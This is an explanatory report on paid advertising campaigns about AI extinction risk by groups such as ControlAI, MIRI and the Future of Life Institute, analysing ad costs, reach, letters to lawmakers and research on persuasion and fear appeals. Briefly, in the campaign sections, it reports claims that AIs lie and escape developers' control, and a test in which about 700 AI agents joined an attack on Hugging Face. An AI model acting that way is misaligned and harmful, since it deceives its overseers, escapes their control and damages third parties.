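# Paid advertising campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI

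## Which campaigns have been run, and what did they tell the public?

Since 2023, a handful of nonprofit groups have paid for radio spots, online ads, sponsored videos, billboards and films to warn the public that advanced AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone. They usually worry about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Most of these groups want governments to slow or prohibit its development, and they advertise because they think governments will not act until voters know about the danger.

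The ads draw much of their authority from a single sentence, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* from May 2023. Its signatories say that reducing the risk should be "a global priority", and they list it with pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't give a probability of extinction or explain how it would happen, so the advertisers have had to add their own claims about both, and these vary widely in strength.

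The animated YouTube channel Rational Animations laid out the argument for extinction risk to a lay audience in a video made with ControlAI, a British advocacy group. The narrator begins with recent progress: in 2019 the language model GPT-2 could answer short factual questions, and by 2025 models were passing PhD-level exams and writing whole applications. If this continues, the narrator says, AI systems will become able to design better AI systems without human help, and progress will then speed up until they are more capable than all of humanity put together. Developers have no reliable way to make AI do what they want, and they have practised only on systems weaker than themselves, which they can catch lying. In the video, AI wipes out humanity without malice, much as people putting up a skyscraper destroy an anthill without hating the ants. The narrator grants that the timing is unknown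 and that other futures are possible, but calls this one the default path.

For years, the risk of human extinction from AI was argued about among specialists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on the problem, turned to the theory of AI agents in 2013 and to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. MIRI (2024) announced in a mission and strategy update that policy and communications were now its top focus because they seemed the most promising way to serve its mission. In a communications strategy, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had tried op-eds, podcasts and interviews, found their effect hard to measure, and wanted to expand into books, videos and possibly film. It has since done a book and a film.

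In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour give a more political reason for addressing the public. They argue that officials seldom take bold positions on their own and instead follow what their colleagues, families, the news and voters are already talking about. They say ControlAI has met with lawmakers more than 300 times, and that most of the time nobody had ever explained extinction risk to the lawmaker. If ignorance is the main obstacle, advertising is an obvious response. But that is far from certain, because a lawmaker who has never heard the argument might still not act after hearing it.

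### How advertisers count

An impression is one showing of an ad to one person, whether or not that person pays attention. A million impressions can mean a million people shown the ad once, or 50,000 people shown it twenty times. Advertisers quote prices as CPM, the cost of a thousand impressions. Miotti and colleagues put the average CPM on YouTube at roughly $9, within a range of about $3 to $23, so a million impressions would ordinarily cost around $9,000.

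Campaigners often add together paid reach (views an advertiser buys) and organic reach (views that come from people's own choice, sharing, or a platform's recommendations). Outsiders then can't tell how many views the money bought. ControlAI's figure of about 200 million impressions in the United States is one such total.

Most ads also include a call to action, such as writing to a lawmaker, signing a pledge or visiting a website. For a small campaign, clicks and signatures may be the only measurable responses.

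### A test ad in Cairns

Nik Samoylov founded the Campaign for AI Safety to win a moratorium on advances in AI capability. In 2023 the campaign ran a test radio ad for a month in Cairns, a city in northern Australia, on the stations Star 102.7 FM and 4CA 846 AM. Samoylov soon noticed that the ad should have mentioned AI in several places, because some listeners tune in halfway through. He was also using surveys to test billboard slogans and longer narratives, aiming to produce a handbook on how to talk to the public about the risk.

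Samoylov told supporters that the campaign's account held $2,073.24, less than the cost of a week of campaigning. He asked them to contribute a narrative for testing, join some 160 others in an online workspace called AGI Moratorium HQ (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever a person can do on a computer), or follow the campaign's new LinkedIn and Instagram pages. Although the campaign was small, some people who shared his worry about AI thought mass outreach was premature and feared that it could accidentally damage later work on policy.

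### ControlAI's turn to extinction alone

ControlAI began in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park. It first campaigned against responsible scaling policies, which the large AI companies were promoting. Under these policies, a developer ties further scaling of its models to safety measures, but ControlAI regarded them as permission to go on scaling without limits. *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI's short account of its work that November and December, claims that the group made AI a front-page topic among British journalists and kept the policies out of the summit's communiqué. Governments had other reasons to keep company policies out of a diplomatic text, and nobody has separated the campaign's influence from the effect of those reasons.

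From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned for laws against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI). Miotti and colleagues still defend that campaign as sincere, but since the end of 2024 the group has worked only on extinction risk. They argue that a ban on superintelligence would require countries to give up economic and military advantages, so politicians will be under pressure to settle for half-measures. They think a public that vaguely dislikes AI would accept those, and that only people who understand that superintelligence could kill everyone will hold out for a ban. ControlAI also considers it a failure if its own staff spend time promoting concern about job loss, AI ethics or autonomous weapons.

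ControlAI presents this policy to the public on a website, *Superintelligent AI*. Under the headline "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war", the group demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence and provides a button marked "Take action". The headline goes further than the 2023 statement, whose signatories listed AI alongside nuclear war as a priority but did not rate the two dangers as equally likely or equally grave. The button leads to ControlAI's preferred call to action, a request to contact one's representative through online tools the group has built. Miotti and colleagues like this request partly because people who have written to a lawmaker once can be asked again.

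Miotti and colleagues describe online advertising and work out its cost from YouTube prices. Their plans for the ad budget do not include billboards. They mention an $8 million Super Bowl spot only as an example of what a budget of $500 million or more would allow, and they are not sure it would be a good use of the money.

ControlAI also reaches the public through content creators. Miotti and colleagues count 14 such collaborations, some paid and some free, but don't separate the two. The list includes Rational Animations and Hank Green, the science communicator known for the YouTube channel SciShow.

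ControlAI sponsored the Rational Animations video and helped write it. Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, an online text about extinction risk, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback over several rounds. At the end, the narrator discloses that ControlAI's support is the reason viewers can watch the video, but adds that the subject has always been important to the channel. He then sends viewers to ControlAI's website to "join the movement". In the script, Frost and Miotti propose to stop, "or at least slow things down", until institutions and science have caught up. This is milder than the outright prohibition that ControlAI now calls for on its website.

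### A book and a plan for influencers

MIRI's first major attempt to reach a mass audience was the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which was advertised on billboards. The title presents human extinction as the certain result of building superintelligence. In a fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) described the book as the main recent focus of its communications team, which had spent substantial time on the launch, interviews and media appearances. The appeal was a little less absolute than the title. MIRI wrote that the default outcome is lethal, but that the world can still prevent it by stopping the race to superintelligence through international coordination.

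Miotti and colleagues call the book excellent but use it as an example of what does not scale. A group with more money can buy more ads, but they write that "you can't publish a book every week".

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety announced in a press release, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, that it had hired Sherman, a Peabody Award-winning journalist who had started a podcast on AI risk in late 2023. He was going to build a network of new podcasts that drew on humour and parental instinct, and to run campaigns with "emotionally resonant video ads", influencers and targeted print placements. He wanted families to discuss AI risk at home. In the release, he said that extinction from AI meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered", which was blunter than anything on ControlAI's website. The release contains no finished ads or budget.

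The Center for AI Safety's work with influencers is easier to trace. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* is a later online pledge led by popular creators, including the engineer Mark Rober and the animation channel Kurzgesagt. The center has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The organisers advertise a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers. Many people subscribe to several of these channels, and some subscribers may never see the pledge, so the number is at best a measure of the possible audience.

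The pledge is also much gentler than Sherman. The organisers write that AI could be the best thing that ever happens to humanity, and that "It could also be the last." After that one hint at extinction, they move on to scams, deepfakes, undermined elections and children growing up with algorithms that no parent chose. Signers ask for a global slowdown through international agreements.

### Eight million dollars, and no extinction

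On 9 February 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for the regulation of AI. Hardin (2026) wrote in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the campaign "could spend up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial six- to seven-figure sum in each state. The news site Cardinal & Pine later reported that the sum for North Carolina was $1.2 million, for television, streaming and online ads.

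The $8 million was a ceiling announced on the first day, but the press soon treated it as a fixed sum. Combs, in *'Protect what's human'*, wrote of "an $8 million advertising blitz" the day after the launch, and Cardinal & Pine also treated the figure as the total for the five states. Neither had a record of actual spending.

The campaign opened with two ads, "Hands" and "Wisdom". They show children riding bikes and playing guitar, farmers running their hands over wheat, and carpenters cutting wood. In one, the narrator says that "our hands built America" and that a machine cannot take pride in a hard day's work. In the other, he asks whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and says that "we should have a say" in the future of AI. Combs reports that the closing text is "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

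None of the lines quoted in the press release or the two news reports mentions extinction or superintelligence. They are about AI replacing people at work, in friendship and in bringing up children. Viewers in Iowa would have had to look up the broader warnings from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, told Cardinal & Pine that there were risks "to the human race as a whole" and gave the country "a year or two to get a handle on things". A few months earlier, FLI had gathered signatures from scientists, politicians and celebrities for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its list of projects also says that Protect What's Human aims for regulation that keeps AI "safe and under our control", which is at least a step towards the extinction argument.

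The $8 million should therefore not be counted as spending on telling Americans that AI could kill them. FLI believes something close to that, but it paid for a different message, which ControlAI would consider the vague unease it tries to avoid. The call to action is also vague. Aguirre said that the public has "to demand change from the government", and Hardin connected the choice of states to bills on safety, privacy, jobs and healthcare. FLI may have judged that this message would be more effective in a year of state legislation. If so, its view of what a worried public will ask for is the opposite of ControlAI's.

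### Do not accept

In November 2026 MIRI returned to stating the risk of extinction outright. Its campaign, made with the creative agency Don't Panic, consists of a film and a website, *Do not accept*, based on the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. MIRI tells visitors that AI companies are deciding the future, and introduces a list of clauses with "Here's what they've signed you up for". The clauses say you accept that the companies' AIs are already escaping their control, that nobody understands how the AIs work, that the companies keep breaking their safety commitments, and that they cannot stop because someone else might build the technology first. The reply "You don't have to accept this" follows each clause.

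MIRI's site supports the clauses with recent news, while the Rational Animations video uses an extrapolated line. For the first clause, MIRI cites an incident in which, during a test, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the broken commitments, it cites Anthropic, which promised in 2023 to pause development it could not make safe and dropped the promise in 2026.

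The one clause about extinction, "this will very likely kill everyone", is as strong as any wording in these campaigns. MIRI includes the 2023 statement in its evidence for this claim, but the statement doesn't address how likely extinction is. Some of its signatories run the companies that the visitor is supposed to refuse. "Very likely" is MIRI's own judgment, consistent with its 2025 appeal, and the statement supports that judgment less than its placement on the page suggests.

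MIRI's campaign asks people to press "I do not accept" and give their name, email address and town. They can also add a job title or a reason. MIRI addresses the refusal to the companies and shows a running count of signatories, while ControlAI directs people to contact their representatives.

rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a post of 10 November on the discussion forum LessWrong, passed on a report that MIRI intended to show the film in cinemas and to add outdoor advertising in New York City. MIRI's chief executive explained the idea behind it: "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it". The first replies on the forum were divided over whether a film that appeals to emotion and leaves the argument to a website can reach people who are new to the subject. Neither the post nor the campaign's website puts a price on any of it.

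## What does the money buy, and how does it compare with other advocacy?

ControlAI has published the most detailed public budget for this kind of advertising, but it doesn't yet have the money. Miotti and colleagues ask for about $50 million a year, say the right figure could be between $30 million and $80 million, and would spend $16 million on buying ads. They compare that sum to the ad spending of the burger chain Shake Shack. About six staff would run the campaign and test new versions of the ads roughly every two weeks.

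### From dollars to showings

At $9 per thousand, $16 million buys about 1.8 billion impressions. It buys 5.3 billion at $3 and 700 million at $23, the expensive end of the range. Miotti and colleagues expect on the order of 2 billion impressions in the United States. They assume that 60% of their ad money goes to the United States, but don't make clear whether the $16 million is the American share or the worldwide total. If it is the total, Americans would see about 1.1 billion impressions at the $9 price.

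They say the average person needs to see each key message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. In their cautious case, they spread 800 million impressions evenly over all of the roughly 267 million American adults. Each adult sees about three ads, less than half the minimum. Even 1.8 billion impressions would come to just under seven each, and ControlAI has more than one message.

The plan is therefore to concentrate the ads. The same 800 million impressions could reach a tenth of adults about 30 times each, or a twentieth about 60 times. Some of those people would plausibly remember the messages, but at least nine adults in ten would not see them. That fits awkwardly with the plan's earlier argument that awareness has to be pervasive throughout society before governments will act.

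The rule of 7 to 10 showings is common in marketing, and Miotti and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in support. They say no academic research backs their next assumption, that people keep responding after dozens of showings. Most studies are about selling products, and they think extinction risk is different because the message is unfamiliar and complicated, and because they want people to bring it up in conversation, which is more demanding than buying something. This may be right, but if people stop responding after ten showings, two thirds of the ads aimed at that tenth of adults are wasted, and the same money could have reached three times as many people.

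### From showings to letters

ControlAI also counts what people do after they hear about the risk. The last column below shows each count divided by its 200 million impressions so far.

| | ControlAI's count | Per million impressions |
|---|---|---|
| US impressions, paid and organic | about 200 million | |
| Email subscribers | 180,000 | 900 |
| People who have contacted a lawmaker | 30,000 | 150 |
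| Messages sent to lawmakers | over 200,000 | about 1,000 |
| Supporters willing to give five minutes a week | about 2,000 | 10 |

These ratios make the ads look more effective than they were. The impressions are American, but about a quarter of the mailing list is British, according to lgonza's 2026 assessment of the group's lobbying, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Some subscribers must also have come from news stories, videos or friends.

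The messages come from fewer people than their number suggests, since the average writer has sent nearly seven. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) counted over 160,000 messages from "30,000+" people up to January 2026. The later plan gives over 200,000 messages but still 30,000 people. The rounding hides some growth in the number of people, so repeat letters could explain most of the increase in messages or only part of it.

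About 2% of ControlAI's subscribers, or some 3,600 people at the list's current size, act on a request when the group emails them one. With $50 million, Miotti and colleagues want 2 million supporters within a year. The list would grow about elevenfold while impressions grow tenfold, so they are assuming that the next 2 billion impressions will bring in supporters at the same rate as the first 200 million, about one for every 1,100. At that rate, each new supporter costs about $9 in advertising.

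Constant returns seem optimistic to me only because the people most receptive to the message are likely to have signed up first, which is a concern for any advertiser. In the cautious case of 800 million impressions, each impression would have to win about two and a half times as many supporters as it does now. Miotti and colleagues expect diminishing returns at much larger budgets. At $500 million or more, their worst case is that thirty times the ad spending brings only four times the impressions. They also think that by then they would have run out of people whom ads alone can mobilise.

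They consider it safe to assume the 2% action rate won't fall tenfold as the list grows. With 2 million supporters, each email would prompt 40,000 people to act if the rate held. If it fell tenfold, 4,000 would act, barely more than today.

Miotti and colleagues estimate, "mostly by gut feeling", that the chance of winning an international ban is about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million a year. They list six barriers, including keeping a good internal culture during rapid growth, making extinction risk a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other major countries, and getting a ban that either includes China or can deter it. If the six were independent, ControlAI would need about a 68% chance of clearing each one to have a 10% chance overall.

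When the plan appeared on LessWrong as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader voted against it because the headline's only support was the footnote about gut feeling, and asked for some record of past forecasts. The authors changed the title and the reader withdrew the vote, but the estimate still has no firmer support.

### Viewer-minutes per dollar

A donor would also want to know whether the same money could do more elsewhere. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare YouTube channels about AI safety on a single scale, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

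QAVM per dollar = (viewer-minutes × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

Viewer-minutes are views multiplied by the length of the video and the share of it that people watch. Abramovitch and Chen used creators' own data where they had it and otherwise assumed that people watched a third of the video. They counted a creator's unpaid time as a cost.

Qa measures the quality of the audience. A random person from anywhere in the world scores 1, and more influential viewers score higher. Qf measures how well the message comes across compared with the videos of Robert Miles, one of the first YouTubers to explain AI safety. A video scores 0.1 if you would trade ten minutes of it for one minute of his. Qm measures how much you want people to hear the message, from −1 to 1. A minute of viewing with scores of 6, 0.5 and 1 counts as 6 × 0.5 × 1 = 3 QAVM.

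Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. For paid promotion of an existing YouTube video, they assumed that a 15-second view costs 3 cents, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar before any quality adjustment. ControlAI's price is lower, at $9 per thousand showings, or just under a cent each. That would buy 28 viewer-minutes per dollar if people watched for 15 seconds, or 9 if they skipped the ad after five.

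Their Super Bowl estimate assumes that a 30-second ad costs $8 million and reaches 120 million people, which makes 60 million viewer-minutes, or 7.5 per dollar. They rounded this to 8 and tripled it because the audience is mostly American, giving 24 QAVM per dollar (22.5 without the rounding). By this estimate, a good channel gets at least six times as many QAVM per dollar.

The comparison is not quite fair, because they left the ad's Qf at 1 while giving almost every channel 0.5 or less. If the Super Bowl ad had the same Qf as short TikTok clips, 0.1, its score would fall to about 2. Abramovitch also considered weighting audiences by income, which would give the average American a Qa of 7 and the ad a score of about 52. Neither cost includes making the ad.

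Several creators disputed their scores. Miles said that Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15, because they overestimated his funding and left out his popular videos on another channel, Computerphile. Chen replied that the $1 million cost was meant to include years of unpaid work. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos and short clips about AI safety, rescored his own YouTube channel at 2.7. Abramovitch and Chen had given it 0.2.

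Abramovitch defended his method and invited readers to put in their own weights. He had rated Miles's audience highly after asking about 50 people, most of them at a venue and a social event in San Francisco, to name AI safety YouTubers. He granted that this biased the sample. He cared especially about viewers who might go on to do technical research. An advertiser who wants letters to Congress should use quite different weights, because a retired voter in a swing state can write one as well as a computer science student can.

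Others objected to counting minutes at all. Michael Dickens argued that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. When he ranked the same channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, six times as many as the runner-up. Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes declines only slightly, and asked when anyone had last acted on a clip shorter than a minute.

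Campaigners who want viewers to act can count the actions directly. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed multiplying views by the rate at which viewers answer a call to action. In his example, a video by the small channel Siliconversations, entirely about how quickly one can email a representative with ControlAI's tool, led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or 2.5%. ControlAI's video with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, from what Trazzi heard from both groups, led to many fewer emails, which would put its rate below 0.15%.

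Trazzi knew of this second result only from conversation, and the two audiences may have differed in how worried they already were. Still, the gap is large, and a campaign that paid by the viewer-minute would have missed it. Trazzi also warned against relying on immediate responses alone, because a video can start a career change that takes years.

### Ads or sponsored videos?

ControlAI has drawn few viewers to its own YouTube channel. Its videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration had 1.6 million views and a SciShow episode it sponsored had 1.8 million, each roughly 200 times that total.

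This is good evidence that established creators can provide an audience that ControlAI lacks, but without the prices we can't tell whether sponsorship is cheaper than ads. A creator who commented on Abramovitch and Chen's work estimated that a sponsor would pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views, or $30 to $70 per thousand views. That is three to eight times ControlAI's CPM for ads. But someone who chooses a ten-minute video about AI risk and watches a third of it spends more than three minutes on the subject. That works out at roughly 50 to 110 viewer-minutes per dollar, well above either estimate for YouTube ads. Most of this advantage disappears if the sponsor gets only a short mention.

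The Future of Life Institute is also paying for videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the institute had funded 30 projects through a digital media programme and planned to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. That would be less than a tenth of the ad budget ControlAI wants. Some of the videos that AI safety groups support don't discuss extinction.

### Ads or meetings with lawmakers?

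ControlAI's best-documented results come from briefings. By May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed its statement after sixteen months of work by about three full-time advisers. lgonza reports that, of the politicians ControlAI briefed who weren't already supporters, 48.5% signed. The more than 10,000 emails sent by British subscribers won far fewer signatures by themselves, an estimated 5 to 10.

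By a rough calculation, briefings look much cheaper per signature than advertising. If an adviser costs $150,000 a year, the advisers' time came to about $5,000 per signature. Counting the entire staff of 9 to 15 people would roughly quadruple that. ControlAI has about 50,000 British subscribers, and their emails won one signature for every 5,000 to 10,000 subscribers. At the hoped-for advertising cost of $9 per subscriber, each of those signatures would cost $45,000 to $90,000. However, the subscribers can write again, and ads may have other benefits.

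lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with the group. They disclose this, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. Much of the data is ControlAI's own. The signatures are also worth less than a vote for a ban: the British statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and most of the people ControlAI briefs are backbenchers. Over roughly the same period, the AI industry and its allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, against about one for ControlAI.

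In Canada, a single employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, according to Miotti and colleagues. The employee himself later reported in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) that the number had passed 135 by November 2026, out of some 430 members of the two houses, and that over 40 parliamentarians publicly supported the Canadian statement. Even if he had briefed all of those supporters, they would make up around 30% of the lawmakers he briefed, a lower share than in Britain, though the Canadian statement had been public only since June.

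The number of lawmakers limits how much can usefully be spent on briefings. With $50 million, Miotti and colleagues would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months. Further meetings would achieve less, while nearly any amount of money can be spent on advertising.

They also think the two methods help each other. A lawmaker who hears about extinction risk in a briefing has more reason to speak up if voters then write about it, and letters from voters may make lawmakers more willing to accept a briefing. ControlAI says on its website that British lawmakers support the campaign partly because of thousands of messages from the public. lgonza's estimate counts signatures that came from emails alone, so it would miss this effect. But the number of emails grew mainly in the second half of 2025, and lgonza judges that the emails don't explain most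 of the signatures.

Earlier British campaigns had mixed results. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and in 2008, three and a half years after the launch, Parliament passed the climate law the campaign wanted. Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote collected 223,737 pledges from voters but only 10,315 emails to candidates. A coalition of over 100 groups backed the Big Ask, and the public already accepted climate change, so ControlAI can't expect to repeat that success with letters alone.

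### What would have happened without the ads?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. At ControlAI's rate of $9 per thousand impressions, 110 million impressions would cost about $1 million, but ads could not have carried the authority of a researcher leaving his job.

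American lawmakers soon called for new rules, as BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported on 10 September. The same day, a member of the public posted a letter to the Senate on Resistbot, a service for writing to officials. The letter, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, gathered at least 645 signatures and asked for much of what ControlAI wants, including a ban on superintelligence. Its writer was "horrified to read today" about the warnings from Anthropic's researchers.

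Any group running ads that week could have wrongly credited its campaign for a rise in letters and subscriptions. It is also possible to give campaigns too little credit, since years of campaigning may have made the public and lawmakers more willing to listen to Coxon. Counts of letters before and after a campaign can't show how much of the change the campaign caused.

Advertisers commonly use holdout tests to separate the effect of their ads from the effect of the news. They withhold the ads from a random group of people or places and compare the results. Both groups get the same news, so a difference between them is evidence of the ads' effect. Advertisers also run brand-lift studies, which survey people who saw an ad and similar people who didn't. None of the advocacy groups appears to have published either kind of study for ads about extinction risk. ControlAI plans to compare versions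 of its ads with one another, which can help it choose the better ad but can't show whether people would have acted without one.

No funder seems to have published an evaluation of the ads either. The closest thing is a set of AI-generated forecasts in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026), by an employee of FutureSearch, which makes the forecasting tool. The tool gave a 39% chance that ControlAI would have 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries outside the United States backing its statements by the end of 2028 without a donation, rising to 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. This 31-point gain was the largest among 18 proposals from AI safety groups, but it concerns lobbying rather than advertising. The author left out projects that aim mainly to raise awareness because they didn't fit the kind of outcome being forecast.

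## Do alarming ads change minds, or do they backfire?

Political ads usually change minds very little, even when professionals make them. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 American presidential race on 34,000 people. Each week for 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people in a national sample to watch either current campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked everyone about the candidates.

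On average, a campaign ad moved viewers' ratings of its target by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the direction the advertiser wanted. This is equivalent to one viewer in twenty moving by a full point and the rest not moving. The effect on how people planned to vote was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and the ad's sponsor and the viewer's party made little difference.

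Single tests sometimes showed much larger effects. One ad seemed to move its target's rating by 0.43 points (*Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the paper's figure of more than 0.5), and another seemed to backfire by nearly half a point. But the ads' results varied no more than chance would produce in samples of 1,000 or 2,000 people. A group that had tested only one of these ads might have concluded that its message worked very well or backfired badly.

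ControlAI will have the same problem if it tests new versions of its ads every two weeks. If about half of viewers support a ban on superintelligence, a survey would need nearly 10,000 viewers per ad to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two ads. Clicks are much easier to collect in those numbers, but they aren't evidence that anyone's beliefs have changed.

Online political ads did no better in 2020. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The researchers removed all political ads from the feeds of a random subset for the six weeks before the presidential election. Facebook users who kept the ads saw an average of 132 impressions, but did not differ detectably from those whose ads were removed in political knowledge, polarisation,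 participation, turnout or opinion of the candidates. The study was large enough to rule out an effect on knowledge of more than 0.043 standard deviations. For comparison, the gap between people with and without a college degree was 0.67 standard deviations.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants to inform the public through Facebook, but most of these ads had other purposes and went to the party's own supporters. Of the presidential ad impressions, 46% were for ads seeking donations and only 26% were for ads meant to persuade. The 132 impressions were also spread over 72 different ads, so the study doesn't test ControlAI's assumption that people keep responding to a message after seeing it dozens of times. Very small effects can also be worth paying for. Allcott and colleagues could not rule out that $1,000 of ads won as many as 30 votes.

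### Is it easier to persuade people about something new?

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 49 field experiments, including nine of their own, on ads, letters, phone calls and doorstep conversations. From the experiments that preceded their own, they estimated that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800. They argue that by then voters have already learned what they want to know about the candidates, and most can follow their party.

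Ballot measures, which let people vote for or against a proposal, have no party label next to the options. The average effect in those campaigns was 3.2 percentage points, roughly 25 times as large.

Extinction risk is more like a ballot measure than a presidential race, because many people have never heard the argument and party loyalty is a weaker guide to what they should think of it. An extinction ad would therefore probably change more minds than an ad for a well-known candidate. It's hard to say how many more, because the ballot experiments tested letters, phone calls and canvassers rather than video ads that people can skip.

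Online ads may have more effect when they give people new information. Allcott and colleagues compare their results with those of earlier studies, including one of Facebook ads about the performance of Mexican municipal incumbents. Those ads won an estimated 23 votes per thousand impressions, while the American ads won less than one. However, the Mexican estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that party ads with over 1.1 million online impressions had only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

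An ad's effects may not last. In one experiment that Kalla and Broockman include, television ads shown long before an election had an effect of 5.4 percentage points when the researchers measured it immediately, but none when they measured again later. In another experiment, mail had an initial effect of 3 points that also disappeared. Kalla and Broockman think this happens because competing messages arrive as the election approaches. Advocates of an AI ban have had much of the public argument about extinction to themselves, but that could change if AI companies start to advertise against them.

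The fading of an ad's effect matters less for some goals than for others. If a group wants voters to support a ban in five years, it has to keep paying to remind them or hope that news and conversation will. The effect only has to last a few minutes if the goal is to get people to write to a lawmaker. This is a good reason to put a call to action in every ad and to collect email addresses, so the group can remind subscribers whose concern has faded.

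### Fear and the way out

Another reason candidate ads are an imperfect comparison is that extinction ads try to frighten people. Psychologists call messages that try to persuade by describing a threat "fear appeals," and have studied them since the 1950s, mostly in public health.

The best-known theory is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992. According to Witte, people first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it scares them, they consider whether they can do what the message recommends (self-efficacy) and whether doing it would help (response efficacy). People who answer yes to both try to control the danger, while others try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or dismissing the message as manipulation. An ad that describes a terrible threat and offers no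 convincing remedy could therefore do more harm than a less frightening one.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, which would put the typical recipient ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The average was 0.43 when the message included a statement that the recommended action works or that people can take it. Messages without such a statement still worked, but the average effect was about half as large, at 0.21. The paper also tested many theories about when fear appeals backfire and found no circumstances in which they do so on average.

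They also found that high fear worked no better than moderate fear. This comparison is based on 21 samples and has a wide margin of error, but it gives advertisers little reason to choose the most horrifying wording. John Sherman's line about slaughtered families may have been no more persuasive than a calmer sentence about the same danger.

The average effect of 0.29 is nearly seven times the largest effect that political ads on Facebook could have had on knowledge. I don't expect paid ads about AI to come close. About four fifths of the samples concerned health, and more than half of the studies took place in laboratories, where people can't scroll past the message. The recommended action was typically something like getting vaccinated, which protects the person who does it, whereas writing to a lawmaker about superintelligence protects nobody unless many other people do the same and governments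 respond. The 13 samples about the environment or society had an average effect of 0.24, so fear appeals can work outside health, though that estimate is much less certain.

The theory has better support when only behaviour is considered. *Threatening communication*, a stricter meta-analysis, included only studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Just six studies qualified, and in those, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations. Both meta-analyses can be right, because the larger one mixes behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. An extinction ad with no believable remedy might convince people of the danger but get very few of them to act.

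Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection also includes a 1965 experiment that varied whom a message threatened. A threat to the listener's family had a large positive effect (0.84), a threat to the nation had none, and a threat to the listener had a negative one. The groups had at most 28 people each, so the experiment is far too weak to base a campaign on. Still, everyone who makes an extinction ad has to choose between emphasizing the death of humanity and the death of people the viewer loves, and this is one of the few results relevant to that choice.

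### Pressing "I do not accept"

MIRI's campaign *Do not accept* describes the greatest possible threat, which the reader also faces, and asks only for a click and a few personal details. In the theory's terms, self-efficacy is about as high as it can be.

The weak point is response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action will work. The refusal is addressed to the AI companies, but according to MIRI's own list of clauses, they cannot stop. A reader who believes that has good reason to doubt that signing will make a difference. The running count of signatories may help by showing that others are refusing too, but MIRI would probably do better to explain how a large number of refusals leads to a government decision.

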